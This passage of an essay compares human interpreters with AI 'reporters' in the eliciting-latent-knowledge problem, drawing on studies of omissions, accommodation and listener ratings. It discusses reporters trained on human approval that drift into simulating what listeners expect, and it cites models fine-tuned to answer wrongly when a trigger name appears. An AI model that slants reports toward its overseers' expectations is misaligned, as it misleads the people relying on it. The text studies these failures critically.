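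Listeners who cannot check the source cannot tell when a rendering has lost or changed something they would act on. A faithful rendering must therefore preserve the claim, how confident the speaker is in it, and whose authority it rests on. The interpreter is free to choose the wording.

| Rendering | Claim | Confidence | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In the auditors' view, a loss of four million is likely" | kept | kept | kept |
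| "We probably lost four million" | kept | kept | lost |
| "The auditors found that we lost four million" | kept | raised | kept |
| "The auditors think we probably lost money" | weakened | kept | kept |

This standard has costs. It gives no credit for preserving tone or humour, so it would be a poor way to judge a translated poem. It also needs care in court, where the exact words of a threat may be the very thing in dispute. In that case the claim is that somebody used those words, and the interpreter can't treat the wording as free. Still, the owner of the vault doesn't need the reporter to have style, so the standard loses little when applied to AI. (Adapting a message to its listener can change any of the three parts, sometimes without anyone intending it.)

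Suppose the predictor mistakes a cleaning robot for a thief and assigns a probability of 0.9 to a swap, though the diamond is safe. The reporter is built on a language model that has read the robot's manual, so it has grounds to put the probability at 0.05. A faithful reporter still tells the owner that the predictor puts the probability of a swap at 0.9. It may add its own estimate of 0.05, as long as the owner can tell the two apart. Reporting only the 0.05 would give the owner a better idea of where the diamond is, but it would hide a fault in the predictor, which the search procedure will keep using to compare plans.

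A model's output can also differ from what the model represents, roughly as a person who misspeaks says something they don't believe. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still recovered the correct answer. A reporter for such a model should follow the latent belief and ignore the error in the output.

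### Whether activations have a meaning

An interpreter can check a translation by asking the speaker what they meant, but a reporter translating a network's activations has no speaker to ask. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. If they're right, a reporter has something definite to be faithful to, though the right explanation may not contain anything an owner would recognise as a diamond.

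An ontology here is the set of concepts a person or system uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's ontology differs from the owner's. Christiano and colleagues imagine humans who think in terms of solid objects while an AI thinks in terms of "atoms and the void". *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to their report, describes two possible predictors. A very simple one might treat the diamond as a basic object that stays the same over time. A more complex one might have a detailed model of physics, in which the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and the camera shows it because light reflects off that arrangement.

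A direct translator for such a predictor has to identify which arrangements of atoms count as this diamond being on this pedestal. Its answer can preserve the predictor's claim and confidence even though it uses none of the predictor's terms.

Christiano and colleagues don't think a mismatch over atoms is very likely in practice. They worry more about messy mismatches, where parts of a model's reasoning match no human concept. Their examples suggest how an answer might still be right in such cases. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI should answer "yes", even if it has no concept of a lasting chair, because "the same chair" is the person's explanation of why the chair looks the same as before. If somebody has swapped the chair for a lookalike, that explanation is false, so answering "yes"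 would be false too.

In a harder example, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, but the AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should say there was none. The researchers admit that the boundaries are fuzzy here. Someone told that miasma was present might sensibly avoid the guests, but might also waste time trying to get rid of a smell. A reporter could instead warn that its answer leaves out something the listener has no concept for.

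### The objection from arbitrary mappings

All these examples assume a correct way to map the predictor's states onto human words. The objection is that a flexible enough mapping can make almost any answer "true" of a network. Suppose the predictor runs four times and ends in states A, B, C and D respectively. The labeller judges the diamond safe in the first three runs and stolen in the fourth, but the third run contained a perfect swap, which the predictor represented. If we define "safe" as "in state A, B or C", all the labeller's answers are true of the network, including the wrong one about the third run.

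This works for any set of answers, not just the labeller's. There are 16 (2⁴) ways to answer "safe" or "stolen" for four runs, and each has a dictionary that makes it true. With more runs the dictionaries get longer, but they still exist as long as the states differ. So it means very little that *some* dictionary makes a reporter's answers true. Worse, if engineers choose the dictionary by how well it fits the labeller's answers, they will prefer the one that reproduces the labeller's mistake.

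Requiring the mapping's answers to be true of the real world doesn't help. *ELK Thought Dump*, a post about the problem, describes two people, Alice and Bob, and observes that when Alice judges Bob's beliefs to be true, she is comparing them with her own, which may be wrong. Also, the predictor that mistook a robot for a thief is wrong about the world, so a correct mapping must give a false answer in that case.

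A better test is whether the mapping also works on cases that nobody used to choose it. The dictionary for A, B, C and D fails this test because it has no entry for a fifth state. In the experiment by Mallen and colleagues, the best probing method recovered 75% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts on questions harder than those it was trained on. That would be surprising if the probe had only memorised a list. But a human simulator also follows a general rule and would work on new cases, so this test can't establish faithfulness on its own.

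The states should also affect the predictor's other forecasts in ways that fit their meaning. For example, if a pattern of activations means "the diamond has gone", putting that pattern into the predictor should make it forecast a lower reading on a scale under the pedestal. The pattern should also keep its meaning from one question to the next, so that the answers never place the diamond both in a robber's pack and on the pedestal. States A, B and C may have nothing in common that could pass such a test.

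The Alignment Research Center proposes a related criterion, under which "the diamond is still there" is the correct translation when the predictor expects to see a diamond for the normal reason. The normal reason is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber designed the fake to look right. Even a replica with every atom in the same position wouldn't count as the original. The arrangement normally persists because it is stable under small disturbances, but here it survived a huge disturbance only because someone rebuilt it.

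The Center admits that it does not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding the explanations may be very hard. The criterion also risks being circular. If "the predictor knows the diamond has gone" simply means "the normal reason doesn't apply", no case could show the criterion to be wrong.

One way to avoid this circularity is to test the criterion where people already know the reasons. The Center suggests using a predictor for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel diagonally, one cell every four steps. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart along a diagonal, and in training a single glider always sets off both, 200 steps apart. After training, two separate gliders set off the sensors with the same timing. The readings are identical, but the experimenter knows the reason for them has changed and can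 check whether the method detects the change.

More than one mapping may still be possible. If the remaining mappings differ only over borderline cases, such as a diamond with half its atoms replaced, the choice matters little to the owner. If they disagreed about an ordinary theft, there might be no fact about which one gave the predictor's belief, and a reporter that confidently chose one would add confidence that the predictor didn't have.

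## When adapting to the listener changes the message

Accommodation is any adjustment of a message to the person who will hear it. An interpreter accommodates a patient by saying "high blood pressure" when the doctor said "hypertension", and also by leaving out the diagnosis because the patient looks frightened. Both changes come from paying attention to the listener, but the first is harmless and the second may do a lot of harm.

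### Why speakers adapt

The term "accommodation" comes from social psychology. In the early 1970s, Howard Giles and others began to develop communication accommodation theory, at first to explain why people shift their accent or language in conversation. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, describe how speakers converge, becoming more like the person they are talking to, or diverge, emphasizing their differences. People often converge because they want approval, and one assumption of the theory is that we tend to like people who resemble us.

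Power affects who adapts to whom. Giles and Ogay cite a study of the American talk-show host Larry King, who moved the pitch of his voice towards President Clinton's. Guests of lower standing, such as Vice-President Dan Quayle, adapted more to King than he did to them. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland report that foremen in a bilingual workplace in Quebec shifted more towards the managers' language than the workers'. In other experiments, speakers with a stronger need for approval matched their partner's loudness and pauses more closely.

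Speakers can adapt only to their idea of the listener. Giles and colleagues describe studies in which people of unequal status started out sounding alike, but each expected the other to talk differently and tried to match that. The lower-status speakers sped up and used a more standard accent, while the higher-status speakers slowed down and used a less standard one, so they ended up sounding less alike. An AI system that adapts its reports to a listener also relies on an estimate of that listener, which may be poor.

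Bell (1984), in *Language style as audience design*, argues that nearly all variation in a person's style is a response to an audience. The addressee, the person spoken to, has the most influence, followed by auditors, who are part of the conversation but not addressed, and then overhearers, who are not part of it but whom the speaker knows are there. Eavesdroppers have no influence because the speaker doesn't know about them. In a courtroom, a witness may be answering a lawyer while the jury listens as auditors, so anything an interpreter does to help the lawyer also reaches the jurors, who decide the case.

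Some of Bell's best evidence comes from New Zealand newscasters who read the news for two stations, switching between them during the day. Their style changed consistently with the station. The newscaster, the studios and the job stayed the same, so it's hard to explain the change by anything except the audience.

Accommodation can extend beyond accent to content. Bell includes content among the things on which speakers converge, and Giles and colleagues include opinions. Speakers can also converge in style while diverging in content. In Montreal in the 1970s, French Canadian shoppers sometimes used fluent English to ask English-speaking shop assistants for a French-speaking assistant instead. They accommodated the assistant's language while delivering a message the assistant probably didn't want to hear, and a faithful interpreter has to be able to do roughly the same.

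Mason (2000), in *Audience design in translating*, suggests that significant differences between an original and its translation may arise because the author and the translator were writing for different audiences. Napier, in *Linguistic Coping Strategies*, studied sign language interpreters at an Australian university lecture, who based their decisions on who they knew was in the audience, what they assumed those people needed and the cues they got from the audience. The risk is in the assumptions, because an interpreter who overestimates what a student already knows may leave out something the student needed.

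### From wording to content

Suppose a doctor says, through an interpreter, "You have hypertension. It probably comes from your kidneys, so we should do a scan." The table lists several ways the interpreter could adapt this, ordered roughly from changes in wording to changes in content.

| Adaptation | What the patient hears | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Register | "You have high blood pressure. It probably comes from your kidneys, so we should do a scan." | A plainer word |
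| Explanation of a term | "You have hypertension, which means high blood pressure. It probably comes from your kidneys, so we should do a scan." | An added definition |
| Reordering | "We should do a scan, because you have hypertension, and it probably comes from your kidneys." | More emphasis on the scan |
| Omission | "You have hypertension, so we should do a scan." | No mention of the kidneys |
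| Hardened confidence | "You have hypertension. It comes from your kidneys, so we should do a scan." | A guess has become a finding |
| Altered claim | "You have hypertension. It probably comes from stress, so we should do a scan." | A different cause |

Confidence can also go the other way, if the interpreter says that the problem "might possibly" come from the kidneys.

Giles and Ogay cite a survey in which doctors, nurses and patients all thought it more appropriate for health professionals to use patients' everyday language than medical jargon. But simplifying can go too far. Younger people often overaccommodate older people by speaking very slowly and choosing very simple topics, regardless of how much the listener can follow. Simplifying this much removes information as well as difficult words.

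Omissions vary most in how much harm they do. *Variability in the perception of fidelity in simultaneous interpretation* (Gile, 1999) summarises advice on omissions from Roderick Jones, the interpreter cited earlier on correcting slips. Jones says an interpreter should skip some of a speaker's announcements about what comes next, especially an announcement that statistics will follow. If the speaker announces whose famous words they will quote, the interpreter should leave out the name. Presumably this keeps the interpreter from promising figures or a quotation and then failing to catch them. Jones also accepts deliberate omissions that make the speech more concise and easier to listen to.

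He sometimes recommends that interpreters add information, for instance when they work as a relay. If only one interpreter at a conference knows Finnish, the others listen to that interpreter's English and translate it into their own languages. They can't check it against the Finnish, so anything unclear in the English is likely to stay unclear in every other language.

Jones's reasons for omitting and adding are about helping people follow the speech, and none of them depends on what the delegates would like to be true. Korpal cites a related distinction by the translation scholar Anthony Pym, who calls an omission low-risk if it doesn't endanger the basic aims of the communication. By that standard, leaving out any mention of the kidneys might be low-risk if the doctor is about to draw them on paper, but high-risk if the patient has to decide whether to pay for a kidney scan.

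### Changing only what the listener believes

A simple test can help show whether adapting a message to a listener has changed the content. The test varies what the listener believes about the matter but keeps the source and the listener's vocabulary the same. If the claim changes, and not just its wording, the speaker has adapted the content to the listener's beliefs.

Suppose a doctor thinks that about one in five patients in a certain man's condition will survive five years. She tells a colleague, "Five-year survival is around 20%." She tells the man's volunteer visitor, who has no medical training and no particular expectations, "Out of every five people this ill, about one is still alive five years later." She tells the man's sister, who is sure he will recover, "Plenty of people get through this."

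The doctor made the same claim to the colleague and the volunteer, although they know different words. She made a much more hopeful claim to the sister, who has the same vocabulary as the volunteer but different beliefs. So the doctor changed the content of her message to suit the sister. To check what she told the colleague, we would need a second colleague who expects the man to recover. If that colleague hears "around 40%", medical vocabulary can't explain the difference.

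The doctor can still be kind to the sister. She can choose a quiet room, talk first about what treatment can do, and ask how much the sister wants to know. If the sister would rather not hear numbers, the doctor can leave them out without misleading her, because the sister knows she hasn't heard them.

The test works poorly when a listener has a misconception that needs correcting. Suppose the doctor says that chemotherapy should give the man more time. This is enough for a listener who knows that the treatment isn't a cure, but a sister who thinks it will cure him also needs to be told that it won't. What the doctor says now depends on what the listener believes, so a strict version of the test would count this helpful correction against the doctor.

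One way round the problem is to compare answers to the same direct question. If both listeners ask whether the chemotherapy will cure him, both should hear "no". The extra sentence is then harmless, because it agrees with what the doctor would have told anyone who asked. (An interpreter who added it unprompted would still be substituting their own knowledge. It would be better to tell the doctor that the sister seems to have misunderstood.)

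Comparing answers doesn't settle questions of emphasis. "One in five survive" and "four in five die" make the same claim, so a doctor could always give the hopeful version to hopeful people and still pass the comparison. If the emphasis matters, someone could ask the listeners afterwards what they think the patient's chances are. Very different estimates would be a bad sign.

The test also misses errors that don't depend on the listener. A doctor who tells every patient that plenty of people get through this would pass. So might a human simulator in the vault example, if it gives every owner the answer that a typical watcher would give. But the test would catch a reporter that tells a trusting owner the diamond is safe and a suspicious owner it is gone when the predictor's activations are the same, because its answer changes with the listener.

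### Style and credibility in court

Interpreting studies rarely vary the listener's belief while holding everything else fixed. Most record real interpreting and compare the interpreter's version with the original, which shows what changed but often not why. Hale, in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, notes that most research on legal interpreting focuses on courtrooms in common-law countries, partly because most courtrooms are open to the public. Police interviews and lawyers' meetings with clients have had less attention.

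Hale's *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses' testimonies?* (2002) found that interpreters in the Spanish-English proceedings it analyzed accurately conveyed the content of witnesses' answers but not their style. Hale later worked this research into a book. According to *Forensic Ling/Discourse*, a LINGUIST List review, the book's data came from seventeen Local Court hearings in New South Wales, Australia.

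If a witness says, "Well, it was, I think it was the blue car," and the interpreter says, "I think it was the blue car," the interpreter has kept the claim and the "I think" but dropped the false start. Jurors use a witness's manner to decide how far to believe them, so the false start may carry information about the witness even if it adds nothing about the car.

Berk-Seligson (2002), in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, studied how people react to Spanish testimony heard through an English interpreter. The Open University describes findings from research of this kind with mock jurors. Interpreters often add politeness, turning "No" into "No, sir", and the mock jurors tended to view witnesses who used such terms more favourably. They also preferred witnesses whose interpreters made their testimony sound more formal in English than it had in Spanish.

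Hesitation can affect verdicts as well. In the experiment in *Well…ah…*, a prosecution witness testified in English or in Spanish through an interpreter, with or without hedges and hesitations. Among people who heard the interpreted Spanish, 47% convicted the defendant when the witness spoke without them, and 34% convicted when he used them. The size of the effect also depended on the juror's dominant language, so the 13-point difference isn't a general figure. Still, it suggests that an interpreter who leaves out a prosecution witness's hedges and hesitations could make a conviction more likely without changing any of the facts in the testimony.

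The interpreter who says "No, sir" could be adapting to how a court expects people to speak, or could be polite in every setting. Hale points out that altered style can help or hurt a witness, so interpreters are probably not simply trying to help one side. They may also not always be able to keep the speaker's style. Lee tested this in *Translatability of Speech Style in Court Interpreting*, using recordings of courtroom examinations and translations by experienced conference interpreters and translators. The study looked at features such as repetition, incoherence and non-standard language.

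### Lost and added content in clinics

Medical studies have focused more on content. Flores and colleagues (2012) recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Twenty visits had a professional interpreter, 27 had an ad hoc interpreter (someone recruited on the day), and ten had no interpreter. The researchers counted 1,884 errors and judged that 18% could have affected the patient's care.

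The proportion of potentially harmful errors was 12% with professionals, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter at all. So by this measure an untrained helper was no better than leaving the doctor and the family to manage in whatever language they shared. (The measure is a share of errors, and says nothing about what a visit with no interpreter failed to cover.)

The kinds of error hint at the causes. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of hospital research, breaks down the results of the 2012 study. "False fluency", which means using a wrong or non-existent word, made up about 14% of professionals' errors and 32% of ad hoc interpreters' errors. These errors come mostly from not knowing the language well enough and have little to do with pleasing anyone. Omissions were common in every group, making up 42% of professionals'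 errors and 46% of ad hoc interpreters' errors, but an omission could have almost any cause.

Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less, and only 2% of their errors were potentially harmful, compared with 12%. Years of experience were not associated with either measure. Perhaps interpreters don't learn much from errors that nobody points out to them, but the study can't show that. It also can't show whether training helped by improving people's memory and vocabulary or by teaching them not to edit.

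An earlier study by Flores and colleagues (2003) has clearer examples of editing. In 13 recorded visits to a children's clinic, they found 396 interpreting errors, about half of them omissions. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies, possibly through inattention. But one interpreter also told a mother not to answer personal questions, which can't have been an accident or the result of the doctor talking too fast.

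Interpreters sometimes intervene to good effect. *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation* recounts a story about a Deaf patient whose doctor was urging him to book surgery. The interpreter secretly signed to him not to make the appointment yet, and told him outside that something about the way the doctor talked had made her distrustful. He got a second opinion and found that he didn't need the operation. The advice was useful, but it didn't come from the doctor, who didn't know the interpreter had given it. This was own-knowledge substitution, although the interpreter had only a suspicion. An interpreter with worse instincts could have led a patient to miss an operation he did need.

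The bilingual nurses in Elderkin-Thompson and colleagues' Californian study come closer to accommodating the listener. But they had clinical expectations of their own, so they may have reported what *they* found plausible without thinking about what the doctor would.

### Overload, habit or deference

Political interpreting poses the same problem on a larger scale. Beaton (2007), in *Interpreted ideologies in institutional discourse*, examined simultaneous interpreting in the European Parliament and found that it tended to strengthen the institution's own outlook, partly through the way interpreters handled key terms and metaphors. Interpreters who work there every week might have absorbed that outlook. But stock phrases are also quick to produce, and an interpreter who is three seconds behind a speaker will use whatever phrase is ready. Because both explanations predict more of the Parliament's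 favourite vocabulary, an increase in that vocabulary alone can't show which one is right.

Researchers have tried to sort omissions by cause. Napier describes a scheme by Barik that separates skipping a single word from losing a longer passage because the interpreter didn't understand it or had fallen too far behind. It also has a category for joining parts of different sentences. Napier asked interpreters to review their own work and discuss their omissions, and found that they were very aware of what they had been doing. Such reviews help with conscious choices, but interpreters can't report shifts they never noticed.

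Changing the speed of the speech gives more direct evidence about overload. When Korpal played trainees a faster recording, they dropped about two more of the expendable passages. The professionals' average rose by about as much, but they were so few and varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The trainees' extra omissions must be related to speed, but some trainees said they dropped redundant material on purpose to keep up with the important parts, so overload and choice can both be involved in the same omission.

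The direction of an interpreter's omissions is not a reliable sign of whether they come from overload or a wish to please. An interpreter who wants to please should omit mostly bad news, while an overloaded one might be expected to omit good and bad news about equally often. But some things are easier to omit than others. "Probably" is short, and the sentence still works without it, so a tired interpreter may drop it and make every speaker sound more certain. This will please a listener who likes certainty, even though the interpreter wasn't trying to please them.

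A better experiment would vary the speed and the listener separately. Suppose interpreters render the same 20 pieces of bad news under four conditions, with these invented results:

| | Listener with no expectations | Listener hoping for good news |
|---|---|---|
| Slow speech | 2 softened | 8 softened |
| Fast speech | 6 softened | 12 softened |

Suppose interpreters produced two softened renderings at baseline, fast speech added four whoever was listening, and a hopeful listener added six at either speed. We could then say how much overload and accommodation each contributed. A recording of a single fast speech to a hopeful audience would show only the total of 12. Most of the evidence from courts, clinics and parliaments is of that kind, so it supports the claim that interpreters alter content more strongly than the claim that they do so for the listener.

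### Remembering the adapted version

Speakers who slant a message may end up believing it. In a 1978 experiment, Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read about a man whose behaviour could be described either kindly or unkindly. The students then wrote a description of him for someone who supposedly liked or disliked him, and they slanted it to suit that reader, which psychologists call audience tuning. Later, their memories of what they had read and their opinions of the man had shifted in the same direction. Students who expected to write a description but never did so did not show the same shift.

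Later experiments reproduced the effect and found limits to it. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) found that people who tuned their message to a member of their own group tended to remember the subject as they had described it, while people who tuned it to an outsider did not. The researchers propose that people adopt the audience's view when they trust the audience to be right about the world, and that slanting the message is not enough by itself.

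If interpreters are affected in the same way, one who softens a patient's complaint for a respected doctor might sincerely remember the complaint as mild. A recording would then be a much better check on what the patient said than asking the interpreter afterwards. But these experiments don't show that trained interpreters, who translate a sentence seconds after hearing it, misremember like this. The students composed descriptions in their own words and had no duty to reproduce a source.

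### Where reporters differ from interpreters

Professional interpreters have a code of conduct that their listeners didn't write. If a doctor would rather not hear a patient's insult, the code gives the interpreter a reason to repeat it anyway, and other interpreters would support that decision. Developers can give an AI reporter a similar rule, but the rule only matters if training has made the reporter follow it. The people who score the reporter's answers during training may be the same people whose expectations it would have to contradict.

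Interpreters work between two people, either of whom can object to a bad rendering. *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation* discusses the work of Cecilia Wadensjö, a sociologist of interpreting, who responds to any claim that an interpreter is neutral by asking "neutral in relation to whom". That question is awkward for a reporter because the listener is the only other party present.

The belief-change test is much cleaner with an AI reporter than with a human interpreter. An interpreter who translates the same speech twice remembers the first attempt, so a researcher can't change only the listener's beliefs. With a model, the researcher can restore exactly the same activations and change only what the reporter is told about the listener.

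Training is the difference between the interpreter and the reporter that should most worry the vault's owner. An interpreter who flatters one doctor still speaks Somali and could translate faithfully if a stricter doctor asked. When a reporter is rewarded for an answer, training changes the reporter so that similar answers become more likely. After enough training, it may no longer contain a direct translator. If the reporter is a second head on the predictor, as Christiano and colleagues describe, engineers would also have to keep the shared parts fixed during training, or the way the predictor represents the diamond could change too.

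## How well listeners can judge fidelity

People who listen to an interpreter, like people who score a reporter's answers, notice whether the sentences flow, the speaker sounds confident, and the content fits what they already thought. They can't tell from these qualities whether the content matches the source, so their approval is weak evidence of fidelity. Researchers who study interpreting have some data on how weak this evidence is.

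Pöchhacker (2001), in *Quality Assessment in Conference and Community Interpreting*, distinguishes how accurately a rendering matches the original from how well it suits the listener. Listeners can judge for themselves whether a rendering is easy to understand, but they have to guess whether it is accurate. Kurz (2001), in *Conference Interpreting*, summarises the interpreting scholar Miriam Shlesinger's argument that smooth delivery may hide large gaps in the message, while a faithful rendering of a muddled speech may sound like bad interpreting.

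### What users say they want

In 1986 Hildegund Bühler asked 47 conference interpreters how important various qualities were in an interpretation, and took their answers to reflect what users wanted too. Kurz tested this by putting eight of Bühler's criteria to 124 delegates at a medical conference, a conference on quality control and a Council of Europe meeting. These are the average ratings on a four-point scale:

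| Quality | Interpreters | Delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Sense consistent with the original | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Logical cohesion | 3.80 | 3.46 |
| Correct terminology | 3.49 | 3.40 |
| Completeness | 3.43 | 3.20 |
| Fluency | 3.49 | 3.10 |
| Pleasant voice | 3.09 | 2.60 |
| Correct grammar | 3.38 | 2.60 |
| Native accent | 2.90 | 2.37 |

The delegates cared most about the quality they were least able to check. (Some could check it a little. Another survey found that Finnish delegates often understood the English speaker and used the interpretation as a support, rather like subtitles.)

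In the largest survey of this kind, Moser's *Expectations of users of conference interpretation*, 94 interpreters interviewed 201 users at 84 meetings. Kurz reports that faithfulness to the original was the expectation users most often raised without prompting. Users may have given more respectable answers because interpreters were interviewing them, but the result agrees with the questionnaires.

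Users also ask for things that can conflict with fidelity. More than two-thirds of the 629 health care and social workers Pöchhacker surveyed in Vienna thought interpreters should simplify and explain what staff said and summarise what clients said. In a Montreal survey that he cites, 90% of health care workers rated faithful translation "very important". The surveys covered different people, so they don't show that anyone held both views. Still, a doctor could easily want fidelity and also be pleased with a short summary that left out the patient's "probably".

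Kurz defines quality as user satisfaction, which she measures as the service people receive minus the service they expected. She grants that clients may not always know what is good for them, but argues that interpreters should try to meet their expectations unless these are unreasonable. Macdonald (2013), in *It Don't Mean a Thing*, doubts that satisfaction surveys can reliably measure something as subjective as quality. Kurz's definition is reasonable for a business that wants repeat customers. But under it, an interpreter who told investors about a smaller loss than the finance director announced would also be rated excellent, as long as the investors didn't find out.

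### What moves their ratings

In surveys, people say what they value in general, but researchers have to play them an interpretation to find out what affects their ratings. In a 1998 experiment, Ángela Collados Aís compared interpretations that had lively intonation but contained mistakes with ones that were correct but monotonous. Listeners generally rated the lively ones higher.

This result is well known, but Collados Aís (2016) reports in *Quality Assessment and Intonation in Simultaneous Interpreting* that a later replication did not confirm the findings on intonation. She also describes a better-controlled test, in which 18 university teachers and students rated two versions of an interpretation that differed only in intonation. One group heard the livelier version first, and the other heard it second. The table shows how many points higher the livelier version scored on a five-point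 scale.

| What people rated | Livelier version first | Monotonous version first |
|---|---|---|
| Intonation | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Overall quality | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| The interpreter's reliability | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy | 0.2 | 0.0 |

When people rated accuracy separately, intonation hardly affected their answers. It had a much larger effect on their ratings of the interpretation's overall quality and the interpreter's reliability. So the experiment doesn't support the strong claim that a good voice makes people think the content is accurate, though 18 raters are too few to rule out a modest effect. The results do suggest that a single overall score is a poor measure of fidelity. If the owner of the vault gives each report one mark out of five, a confident tone could raise the mark even if the owner would have judged accuracy more carefully when asked about it directly.

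Disappointment can also affect how listeners rate an interpretation. Cheung (2015), in *Scapegoating the interpreter for listeners' dissatisfaction with their level of understanding*, had 173 people listen to a speech interpreted into Cantonese with a foreign accent and then answer twenty questions about it. Before rating the interpretation, one group saw their true scores, a second saw scores with two points added, and a third saw scores with two points taken off. The third group's opinion of the interpretation differed significantly from the first group's, and Cheung concludes that they blamed the interpreter for their low scores. Adding two points made no significant difference. An owner might similarly mark a report down because they dislike what it means for the diamond, although Cheung tested disappointment with a score, not with the content of a speech.

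Pradas Macías and Sánchez Santa-Bárbara (2023), in *Same interpretation – different gender*, compared the same people's expectations and ratings. They asked 116 students in Granada what they expected of interpreters, then played them two or three minutes of a European Parliament speech interpreted from German into Spanish. Half heard the original recording of the female interpreter, and half heard it altered to sound like a man.

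Beforehand, the students said they expected interpretations to be faithful, with average ratings of 6.2 out of 7 among those studying translation and interpreting and 5.6 among those studying politics and sociology. Afterwards, five groups of ratings accounted for 68% of the variation in the overall marks. The strongest predictor, which the researchers called "perception", combined ratings of the interpretation's apparent faithfulness, its coherence, and how easy it was to understand and follow. The others covered the interpreter's professional manner, fluency, pauses, and features of delivery such as speed and intonation.

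The researchers conclude that form matters more than content. Their data can't quite establish this, because "perception" combines faithfulness with ease of listening. The same students also gave all the ratings at the same time, so those who liked the interpreter may have rated everything higher. The study also used a convenience sample. Still, it's telling that the students, when asked, rated faithfulness to a German speech after listening to a recording in Spanish.

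The two groups of students also disagreed about the woman's version. The translation and interpreting students gave it an average of 8.1 out of 10, one point more than the other group did.

*Audience feedback on platform-mediated simultaneous interpreting in a livestream chat* (2026) analyses 1,405 unsolicited comments that viewers posted about the interpreting during a 2024 broadcast of a speech by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of the evaluation was praise for the interpreters' competence. Many viewers also speculated that the voice belonged to an AI, often before commenting on the quality of the interpreting.

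One older result suggests that knowing what was originally said changes which faults people notice. In a Polish survey that Kurz describes, speakers and listeners agreed that wrong terminology was the worst fault in an interpretation. After that, speakers, who knew what they had said, were bothered by inexact rendering, and listeners by unfinished sentences and bad grammar.

### Assessors who have the source

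Two experiments by Daniel Gile suggest that the problem shrinks but does not disappear when assessors can compare the rendering with the original.

The first, which Gile describes in *Fidelity Assessment in Consecutive Interpretation* (1995), took place in a classroom. A speaker talked in French for just under two minutes, and an interpreter then gave an English version of about a minute and a half. The students playing the delegates understood both languages very well but still missed errors, including some they agreed were flagrant when somebody pointed them out. Some people, including the speaker, also reported errors that the transcript shows the interpreter never made. The number of errors reported varied widely from person to person, but the ratings of overall fidelity were surprisingly close.

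Gile attributes the missed errors to memory. After about a second, people lose the exact wording of a sentence and keep only its general meaning, so they overlook small changes. They can also miss larger errors if minutes pass between the original and the rendering. In simultaneous interpreting, the original and the rendering overlap, so a listener who compares one phrase with its translation misses the next. Gile thinks such listeners can probably only check samples.

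His second experiment, published in 1999, made the comparison easier. It used the first three minutes of a real interpretation from a UNESCO meeting, in which an interpreter with more than 15 years' experience had put an English speech into French. Gile gave the material to 96 people. Half of them read transcripts of the speech and the interpretation. The other half had a transcript of the speech and heard the interpretation sentence by sentence, so that they wouldn't forget errors before marking them. Gile recorded the same French words in his own voice to conceal the interpreter's identity. Everyone marked errors and omissions, without a definition of either, and 75 of them also rated fidelity from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good").

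The number of errors people reported ranged from 0 to 33. Both extremes came from professional interpreters reading the same transcript.

| Assessors | Number | Average errors reported | Range | Average fidelity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters, reading | 28 | 6.9 | 0–33 | 3.9 (15 people) |
| Translation teachers, reading | 8 | 7.1 | 2–15 | not asked |
| Doctoral students, reading | 12 | 9.3 | 1–17 | 3.5 |
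| Interpreters, listening | 18 | 2.9 | 0–7 | 4.3 |
| Translation and interpreting students, listening | 26 | 4.3 | 1–12 | 4.2 |
| Scholars who were not interpreters, listening | 4 | 4.5 | 0–12 | 4.5 |

In Gile's study, the 28 interpreters who read transcripts reported an average of 6.86 errors, while the 15 of them who also rated fidelity averaged 4.9. The other 13 averaged about 9, largely because two of them reported 24 and 33 errors. The 4.9 is fairer to compare with the average for the interpreters who listened, because they also rated fidelity. By either figure, the readers found more errors than the listeners.

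The number of errors someone found was a poor guide to how faithful they thought the interpretation was. Two interpreters rated it 4, though one had found no errors and the other nine. A scholar who reported twelve errors gave it the top mark. Ratings tended to fall slightly as the error count rose. In Gile's individual scores, the correlation between the two is about −0.4 for the interpreters who read, −0.3 for those who listened and −0.5 for the doctoral students, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. In groups of 12 to 18 people, correlations of that size could be due to chance.

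Gile suggests that people may notice small differences without being able to say which words are at fault, or may confuse fidelity with style. Several readers underlined a phrase and then erased the mark because they decided it was only awkward French.

Gile's examples show what the assessors disagreed about. The interpreter began with "Bien", roughly "All right", which wasn't in the original. More than half of the non-interpreters who read the transcript marked this as an error, but nobody who listened did. In a less trivial case, Noble said of some uninformative films, "that wasn't my fault", and the French version was "Ça n'était pas vraiment ma faute", literally "it wasn't really my fault". Gile counts this as added emphasis, and some assessors thought it was just natural French. It could also be read as weakening her denial, which would change the confidence she expressed. At least three-quarters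 of each group didn't mark it as an error.

The study used one speech and one interpretation, and Gile recruited whoever was available, including colleagues and people attending a workshop. The readers and the listeners were different people, so the difference between the two groups may not be entirely due to the medium. The most important limit is that the interpretation contained no serious error. People who disagree about "Bien" might all object if an interpreter left out a drug allergy. The classroom experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because people there missed flagrant errors, but they had to rely on memory and couldn't read the interpretation.

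### What this means for rating reporters

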